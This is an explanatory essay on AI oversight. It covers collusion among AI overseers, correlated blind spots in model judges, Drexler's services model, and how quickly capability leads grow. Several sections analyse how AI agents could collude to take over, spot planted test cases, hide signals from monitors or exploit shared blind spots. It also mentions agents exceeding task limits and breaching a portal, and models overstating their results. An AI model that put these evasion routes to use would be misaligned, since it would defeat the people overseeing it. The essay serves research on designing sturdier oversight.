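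## Can many AI systems oversee one another without colluding or sharing blind spots?

Ten AI reviewers can catch far more harmful plans than one, as long as they report what they find and don't all overlook the same things. But they might collude, which means cooperating against the people who rely on them to check one another, by deliberately staying silent. They might also make correlated errors, where they all honestly miss the same problem, and people would see unanimous approval in either case.

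### What makes collusion easier or harder

Drexler examined collusion in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He wanted people to be able to use superintelligent-level oracles to work on AI safety itself. A common objection is that no such oracle would be trustworthy, and that several of them would collude if people asked them to check each other's answers. Drexler replied that this depends on how people set the systems up:

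| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one refuses to take part | The others can still succeed | The collusion fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions that everyone can see | One-off, with most actions hidden |
| Knowledge | All of them know these conditions, and know that the others do | Many important facts are not common knowledge |

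Two petrol stations on the same road can keep their prices high without discussing it, because each can see the other's sign and knows that the other would match a price cut the next day. Fifty builders submitting sealed bids for a single job would find it much harder to keep their bids high without discussing it.

Drexler argues that developers would choose most of the conditions in the right-hand column anyway, because they also produce better answers. Several different systems would compete to propose solutions, and a varied group of critics would work against the proposers by looking for faults. Each system could be a fixed product that works on many problems but keeps no memory of them, so every decision would be a one-off. It would receive only the information it needed for its task, which would usually exclude the wider situation.

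The chance that a deception succeeds depends heavily on how the critics' verdicts are combined. Suppose each of ten critics independently has an 80% chance of going along with a deception. If a proposal needs six approvals, the deception succeeds about 97% of the time. If a single objection can block the proposal, all ten critics have to go along, which happens only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). With 20 critics under the same rule, the chance is about 1%. This is why Drexler thinks adding more untrustworthy systems can make the arrangement safer.

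However, if the ten critics are copies of one model, and there is an 80% chance that this model is the kind that colludes, the chance that all of them collude is also about 80%, and adding more copies wouldn't reduce it. Someone also has to examine each objection, because a misaligned critic could use its veto to block good proposals.

Developers in 2026 often don't follow Drexler's design. Many services share a few foundation models, and agents work together in teams over long tasks. Bengio has warned that agents had coordinated towards goals nobody specified, which suggests that collusion is already a practical concern.

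### Would capable agents find common cause?

Some people think sufficiently capable agents would cooperate against us even if they wanted different things. Suppose one agent wants to fill the world with factories and another wants to fill it with libraries. Each might prefer getting half the world to leaving people in charge, since people could switch it off. So the two agents could help each other take over and then split the world. They might not need to communicate if each could work out that the other would reason the same way.

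Drexler considers an extreme version of this argument, in which almost isolated superintelligences infer that others like them exist and all decide to collude. He replies that systems this clever would also infer that there were superintelligent-level systems unlike them, including some assigned to judge or compete with them, and would conclude that deception was risky or impossible. He agrees with Christiano, who wrote that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions" and that nobody had yet stated them clearly enough to assess.

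In an invented example, ten agents have a 50% chance of taking over the world if all of them keep the plan secret, and they would share the world equally. Each agent's expected share is then 5%. If any agent exposes the plan, the plan fails and that agent gets a reward it values as much as 1% of the world.

An agent that is 99% sure that each of the other nine will join expects to get about 4.6% by joining (0.05 × 0.99⁹), so it joins. If it is only 70% sure of each, it expects about 0.2% and does better by exposing the plan. It should join only if it is at least 84% sure of each.

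Drexler is therefore right that collusion can be fragile, especially among many systems that know little about each other. But copies of one model could be very sure of what the others will do, and more capable agents may be better at predicting each other. The example also assumes that every agent wants a share of the world. A service that only wants to finish today's translation would gain nothing from colluding, so the risk of collusion depends a lot on whether training produces services like that.

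### Overseers strong enough to take over

Carlsmith worries that only other superintelligent agents may be able to stop a superintelligent agent, which he finds plausible but not certain. If he is right, people would need a group of agents strong enough to restrain any one member, and that group would also be strong enough to take over if its members worked together. Adding more agents would make each one easier to restrain but the group more powerful. A country has a similar problem with its army, which must be able to defeat a rebellious general but could also seize power itself.

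Carlsmith distinguishes trusted overseers, which people can assume are not scheming against them, from untrusted ones. People and very weak AI systems are trusted, while another copy of the agent under supervision is not. To make collusion by untrusted overseers harder, he suggests limiting their communication with the agent, rewording the messages they exchange to disrupt hidden signals, and having trusted reviewers check some of the work. People could also plant harmful proposals to see whether the overseers report them.

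Suppose an overseer deliberately lets through one in ten harmful proposals and can't tell planted ones from real ones. After 20 planted proposals, there is an 88% chance that people have caught it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). But if it can recognise the planted proposals, it will report all of them and pass every test.

Carlsmith's main concern about such measures is that superintelligent agents might find ways to collude that people could neither predict nor notice. He thinks the measures could still make collusion harder, but that people shouldn't rely on them.

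Drexler's conditions are good design advice, and they seem most reliable for bounded services that people can test separately. They are less reassuring for a group of general agents with long-term goals, because people might not be able to tell whether the conditions still held, and the agents would need to collude successfully only once.

### Superintelligences in separate boxes

Another proposal, *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025), tries to prevent collusion by boxing the overseers as well. Several very different superintelligences, each in its own box, would check one another's work. People would take no part in the checking, because a superintelligence might deceive them or use contact with them to influence the outside world.

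Each superintelligence can modify itself if the others approve, with the long-term aim of becoming aligned. It then submits a written proof that it is aligned, and automatic monitors attach a description of its hardware and software. The others judge the proof without seeing each other's verdicts. They gain reputation for correct verdicts and lose it for wrong ones. A superintelligence may leave its box once it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof. The system terminates any superintelligence that the others catch hiding messages in its submissions.

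No person decides which verdicts are correct, so the protocol relies on the largest group of superintelligences that consistently agree with each other. Negozio compares the superintelligences to students who say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. If the professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, those telling the truth will agree, but liars probably won't.

Negozio states this as a theorem. Suppose each honest superintelligence misjudges 10% of submissions, and their errors are independent. Two honest systems then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The theorem assumes a pair with at least one dishonest member agrees only 50% of the time. With ten superintelligences, at least two of them honest, and 500 submissions, the chance of correctly identifying the honest group is at least 99.6%.

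The argument depends mostly on the 50% assumption, which is hard to believe. Two dishonest superintelligences that accepted every proof would always agree, even without communicating. This would be an obvious policy if they all wanted to get out, as Negozio assumes. A more patient superintelligence could judge 499 submissions honestly and lie only about the one that mattered. It would agree with the honest members about as often as they agreed with each other, so it would end up in their group.

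Negozio argues that isolated systems can agree only on the truth, because there are countless possible lies but only one truth. This is reasonable if the systems have to invent something, such as a false definition of alignment, but much less convincing if they only have to answer yes or no.

Negozio also lists several limitations. The protocol doesn't explain how to create superintelligences, how to make them different enough from each other, or how to build boxes that hold them. It would need a lot of computing power. Keeping several superintelligences also increases the chance that at least one escapes. If each of ten boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 9.6%. If the protocol worked as intended, it would release a superintelligence that no person had checked.

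### Five honest overseers with the same blind spot

Overseers that don't collude may still all fail on the same cases. If five honest overseers each miss 10% of harmful plans and their errors are independent, only one harmful plan in 100,000 will get past all five (0.1⁵).

Now suppose each overseer is as accurate as before, but half of its misses fall in a blind spot that all five share. This blind spot covers 5% of harmful plans, and all five overseers miss every plan in it. Outside it, all five almost never miss the same plan, so the chance that they all fail is about 5%, which is 5,000 times as high as before.

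| Number of overseers | All miss the plan, independent errors | All miss the plan, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

The second overseer helps a lot in both cases, but further overseers add almost nothing if they share the blind spot. Even if only a tenth of each overseer's misses were shared, about 1% of harmful plans would still get past all five.

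These figures assume that harmful plans are spread randomly across the cases. A misaligned agent that discovered the blind spot could put every harmful plan in it, and the overseers would miss them all. If the agent was built on the same foundation model as its overseers, it might find the blind spot by looking for plans whose flaws it had trouble seeing itself.

### Do today's models make the same mistakes?

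Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that we would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options would agree on about 81.3% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree only as often as they would if their errors were unrelated, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

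The researchers applied it to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. This held for all 14 subjects in one question set, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because their developers used similar training data.

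Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to grade the answers of up to 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher grades to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model to be right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%. An AI overseer may therefore be most lenient towards an agent that resembles it.

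The study shows a correlation but doesn't establish its cause, and all its similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found much the same thing in the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models again had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

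Some of this agreement may be harmless. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, good models that all answer correctly will appear to make the same mistake. But neither explanation would make it safe to count the models' votes as independent.

### Nine judges with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel of models suffers from shared blind spots. The nine models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

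Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. No number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise this above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

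Many of these questions are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. It was worth about two votes when the task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli's figure lowers the earlier estimate for ten services reviewing a harmful plan. If the ten are worth only about 2.2 independent reviewers, the chance of catching the plan falls from 94% to roughly 46% for services a generation behind the agent, and from 99.9% to roughly 78% for those at its level. The calculation is crude because the formula is designed for averages, not for a rule under which one objection is enough. But it suggests that the advantage of having many services could be much smaller than it first appeared.

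### How much does diversity help?

Using models from different companies seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have different developers. Choosing the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's value to 1.9 votes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a different family may achieve so little. If two overseers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

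p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part depends only on how accurate the overseers are, while the second also depends on how similar their errors are. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal states of 15 open-weight models from five families to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the chance that both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that chance rose slightly.

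Suppose two overseers each have an error rate of 10%. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance of a shared error from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each overseer's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers that chance to 2.0%. Choosing a more accurate overseer may therefore be better than choosing a more unusual one, though the trend Goel and colleagues found could reduce the benefit.

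Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors when nobody knows the correct answer. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two overseers accept both claims, they are both wrong about whichever claim is false. People could similarly ask each overseer, in separate sessions, whether a plan is safe and whether it is dangerous. But the test can't detect a shared error if both overseers are consistent, for example if they both say that a dangerous plan is safe and deny that it is dangerous.

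Giving overseers different information may be more useful than using overseers from different developers. At the water treatment plant, one overseer could read the chlorine sensors while another received laboratory tests of tap water from around the town. A faulty sensor would mislead the first but not the second, even if both were copies of the same model. Some checks, such as a computer-checked proof that a program can't open a particular valve, don't have to rely on a language model's judgement.

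Adding people to a panel could also make it more varied. Kohli estimated that panels of people doing the same tasks were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as panels of models, although the estimate treated the people as interchangeable. People should help most with plans they can understand. If a plan relied on chemistry that no person knew, their votes would be independent of the models' votes but not much better than guesses.

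## Will services come first, and stay ahead?

Ten services a generation behind a dangerous agent could catch many of its harmful plans, but only if people are already using those services when the agent arrives. Drexler's argument therefore depends on services arriving long enough before the agent for people to build the defences he has in mind.

### Why Drexler expects services before agents

Drexler begins with the usual story of a runaway AI, in which a system improves itself until it can take over the world. In that story, the AI becomes good at developing AI before it becomes good at modelling the world and planning to seize control. Its developers would therefore have a system that excelled at developing AI, and experience with its weaker predecessors, before they had a dangerous agent. They could use it to produce whatever systems customers wanted, and Drexler sees no practical reason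 to build it into an agent that rewrites itself.

Drexler also expects services to be easier to build, because they extend what companies already do, one tool at a time. In 2019, people widely thought that a general agent would need conceptual breakthroughs. Unlike some of these people, Drexler doesn't expect a single integrated agent to be simpler than a large collection of services, because an agent that can do everything has to contain the equivalent of every service, plus something to coordinate them. He considers the apparent simplicity an illusion, since integration hides this work without reducing it.

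His third reason is that customers would have little need for a risky agent if services could already do its work.

These are reasons to expect services first, but they give little indication of how much later the agent would arrive. Drexler calls the time in between "unopposed preparation". People would have superintelligent-level services and could devote enormous resources to designing and installing protection. No hostile agent of similar ability would yet exist to steal their plans or attack half-finished defences. He describes this as an abstract sketch and doesn't estimate how long the period would last.

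### Why wouldn't somebody build the agent at once?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had read a draft of Drexler's report, doubted that there would be any such period. If services can do any task, they can help build a general agent. Dai asked why nobody would order one, or assemble one from existing services, as soon as this became possible. Suppose a service that can design any AI system in a week goes on sale on a Monday. A customer who orders an agent that day, with the goal of making as much money as possible, would have it the following Monday, so defenders would have only seven days to prepare.

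Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of the report, suggested Drexler might answer that services could do anything the agent could, so there would be little reason to order it. Dai replied that some people would order it for the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready. Shah thought Drexler would say that the agent couldn't do this, because it wouldn't be much more capable than all the services together. Dai asked why, in that case, Drexler proposed such elaborate defences against agents.

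Shah's second answer makes the period of preparation less necessary, because an agent no stronger than the services around it would be much easier to stop. But it doesn't show that there would be such a period. Defenders would need some time even against an equal, because they have to install their protection across thousands of organisations, while an attacker only has to find one that hasn't finished.

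Dai's best guess was that Drexler was relying on the conceptual breakthroughs. Shah gave a more specific reason to expect a delay. Existing training methods rewarded results over a limited period, so it was unclear how developers would use them to produce an AI that planned over years. This was a reasonable argument in 2019, but it depended on people not knowing how to do this, and developers had strong commercial reasons to find out.

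Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report in 2019, thought one of its weakest parts was the assumption that fairly responsible organisations would develop services well before anyone else could build an equally powerful AI. He was still about 50% confident that Drexler's approach, with a normal degree of vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe, though he made that estimate before modern language models appeared. He also suggested that if developers found they had to give their systems broad goals to compete, this would be a warning sign that something had gone wrong with the services model.

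### Would separate services lose to integrated systems?

Services might come first and then fall behind, as Shah expected for most tasks. Developers would begin with several components, because that needs less computing power, and would gradually replace them with a single network trained on the whole task. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

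Ngo used his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. He relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations, reading and general knowledge, that changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it may take less work to build them once, in a single system.

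Some service would also have to combine the others for each new job. Ngo thought this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans, which would make it much like the agent people wanted to avoid. If a company's human chief executive could no longer improve on the coordinator's advice, the owners might remove the executive and tell the system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

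*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a map of disagreements in the field, treats the contest between modular and integrated systems as an open question. It points out that people specialise even though each can learn almost anything, which seems to favour modular systems. But people may specialise only because a human brain is small, and a developer can make a neural network larger.

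### The pressure to let AI act

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a related argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only provides information, and people decide what to do with it. Branwen expects agents to replace such tools for two reasons.

One reason to let AI systems act without a person is economic. If a person accounts for half the time that a trading system takes over each decision, no improvement in the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. The person may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

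Branwen's other reason is that acting helps an AI learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. For the same reason, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. An agent can also decline to act when acting wouldn't help, so with enough experience to know when to hold back, it should do at least as well as a tool.

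This is a strong argument that developers will give AI more freedom to act, but it doesn't show that they will give it open-ended goals. Shah separated these questions in his discussion with Drexler. Training can direct a system towards one bounded task even if the system is integrated and nobody understands how it works inside. An AI travel agent that spends an afternoon booking flights and hotels can act and learn without needing a plan for next year.

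Customers may also accept some delay for safety. McCluskey considered a search for a cancer cure in which people check each stage of the work. He thought most people would accept the hours or months this might add. A trading firm or an army under attack would be less patient. Drexler himself called agents built to make as much money as possible an especially difficult problem, because that goal has no natural end.

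### How AI development compares with the forecast

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Companies have since adapted a few large general models to many jobs, which affects both the cost of abilities and the order in which they arrive. If a company trains a separate system for every task, translation might arrive years before engineering, and engineering years before hacking. With a general model, all three may improve at the same time, so defenders have less chance to use one service to prepare for the dangers of the next.

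Language models got most of their knowledge by predicting text, not by acting in the world. This was closer to Drexler's picture than to the agents many people had expected. But developers then trained the same models to use tools and carry out long tasks, as one would expect from Branwen's argument. By 2023, Drexler accepted that language models had significantly weakened his argument that putting many functions in one system was too complex, though he didn't think they had refuted it.

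Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023) explained how general models could fit into his company-like arrangement of planners, critics, task-focused agents and monitors. A large general model could fill any or all of these roles. A company could run the same model as planner, critic and monitor in separate sessions, provided no session had both the authority to choose a plan and the means to carry it out.

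This answers part of Ngo's dilemma, because each component can be as capable as a unified agent. But it makes the order of events depend much more on people's choices. A customer who has such a model can divide the work among several roles, or give one copy a goal, a set of tools and permission to continue. The second arrangement is simpler and often cheaper, since nobody has to pay for critics. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, whatever their roles.

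The position in late 2026 fits some parts of the 2019 forecast much better than others:

| Part of the services picture | Late 2026 | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI gradually automates AI research, without one system rewriting itself | AI does a growing share of the research inside several companies | Yes |
| Most systems specialise in one task | A few general models do many tasks | No |
| Services come well before general agents | Developers offer the same model as both a service and an agent | No |
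| Tasks have limits on time and resources | Most do, but some agents have gone beyond their limits | Partly |
| More AI capability exists outside any box than inside | Many capable models are in wide use, but developers keep their strongest ones inside for a time | Partly |

The last row matters most for containment. Drexler expected any particular AI to exist alongside others of similar ability. That is broadly true of the models people can buy. But a company's newest model may be well ahead of everything outside the company, and its developers know less about its behaviour than about that of their older models. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal and ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. If an agent like that were both misaligned and far ahead of released models, outside defenders would be a generation behind it.

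A developer can reduce this problem by giving defenders access to a new model before using it widely. OpenAI's plan to release Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities in stages is a step in this direction.

### How quickly does a lead disappear?

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the time horizon of the best models of early 2025 at about 50 minutes, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder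 tasks with checkable answers.

Faster progress makes slow defences much less useful. If a bank designs its protection against today's models, the table gives how much longer the best models' time horizon will be when the bank finishes:

| Time needed to install the defence | If the horizon doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
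| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 102 times |

A time horizon doesn't directly measure an AI's skill at attacking a bank, and the trend may not continue for two years. But a year-long project now has to allow for much more change than before. This favours defences that don't depend on the attacker's ability, such as a computer-checked proof or a channel the bank has physically disconnected.

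The useful services may also arrive in an inconvenient order, with those that depend on judgement coming later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests of judgement that METR included in the November update. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but training is harder when people disagree about what counts as success or have to wait a long time to see it.

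We can check a claimed security flaw by trying the attack, but deciding whether an agent's ten-year plan for a national power grid is safe takes judgement. We might therefore get excellent services for breaking into computers, and for testing our own, before we get equally good ones for overseeing an agent's plans. Drexler's services would be comprehensive only once the oversight services were as good as the security ones.

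### Could AI research open a wider gap?

The lead could change quickly if AI starts doing most of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for signs of this inside one leading company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

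Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that progress will run away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats how soon AI will fully automate AI research and what happens afterwards as separate questions. Runaway progress needs a complete loop in which better models do more research work, the extra work produces more progress, and that progress leads to still better models. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so more work might achieve little without more computers.

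Davidson thinks a doubling of speed counts against the strongest version of that objection, since a shortage of computing power hasn't yet prevented it. But the shortage could matter later, and some new methods may appear only when developers train larger models. He substantially changed his estimate of how soon full automation would come, and more moderately changed his estimate of the chance of runaway progress.

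Epoch AI, a research group, reached a less dramatic result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not been exposed to. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

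Both findings can be right. Much of research is writing code, running experiments and looking for mistakes, so AI could double the pace while people still supplied most of the important ideas. This is close to Drexler's account of gradual automation. If AI could supply those ideas too, a company would depend much less on its researchers.

Drexler recognised that rapidly improving private tools could open wide gaps between developers. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals, and AI then doubles its pace but not theirs. Over the next year it makes two years' worth of progress while they make one, so its lead grows to 18 months' worth. The world could use that lead to prepare if the company's models are trustworthy and it shares them with defenders. But if its newest agent is misaligned, nobody outside the company has an AI of similar ability to help stop it.

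### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Even a defender with the best model needs time to fix the flaws it finds. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that the patches could cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. Engineers therefore have good reason to test each patch before installing it, but testing leaves the flaw open for longer.

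Suppose a new closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a hospital group's software on its first day, and the hospitals can safely install ten repairs a day, so they need 100 days to fix everything. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at finding and exploiting flaws. If the hospitals get the closed model as soon as it exists, they can therefore finish at least three weeks before attackers have an unrestricted model of the same ability. But if the developer keeps the model private for two months and open models are only four months behind, the hospitals have about 60 days, and 400 flaws will still be unrepaired when attackers get an equally able model.

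This example leaves out attackers who steal the closed model or get past its safeguards, and it assumes that the first search finds every flaw. When a stronger model appears, the hospitals have to search again. They might do better to replace the worst software than to keep repairing it, but replacing it usually takes much longer than 100 days.

AI can help with the repairs as well as the search, by writing patches and testing them on a copy of the hospital's network. That could shorten the 100 days considerably. AI can't remove every delay, because somebody may still have to switch off a scanner that patients need or wait for its manufacturer to approve the change.

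### A deliberate interval

Governments could try to create a long period of preparation if technology doesn't provide one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a limited version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He also proposes outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

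The wait would delay the step that could make a lead grow fastest. It would give testers time to look for misalignment before the model influenced its successor. Defenders could also start using the model during the wait if they had access to it. In the hospital example, they could repair 600 of the 1,000 flaws in 60 days and 900 in 90 days, though an attacker may need only one of those that remain.

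Sixty days is also short given how long companies can take to notice trouble. OpenAI's security team needed 54 days to identify the Medicare breach. If a new model did something similar on the tenth day of a 60-day wait, and the company took as long to find it, the wait would end before anyone knew. Better monitoring would make a wait of the same length more useful.

The preparation would be unopposed only if every developer near the frontier waited. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a rival that progresses at the same speed but ignores the rule. If each wait delays the careful company by three months, its lead will be gone after two models. A national law can bind companies within its jurisdiction, but a rival abroad would need some other reason to comply, such as an international agreement with reliable inspections.

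Making companies wait before they use a new model for AI research would also leave its other uses open, unless the law restricted them too. A company could spend the 90 days running the model as an agent for customers, with access to their email, software and money. To contain the model, people would also need time to prepare before it got that wider access.
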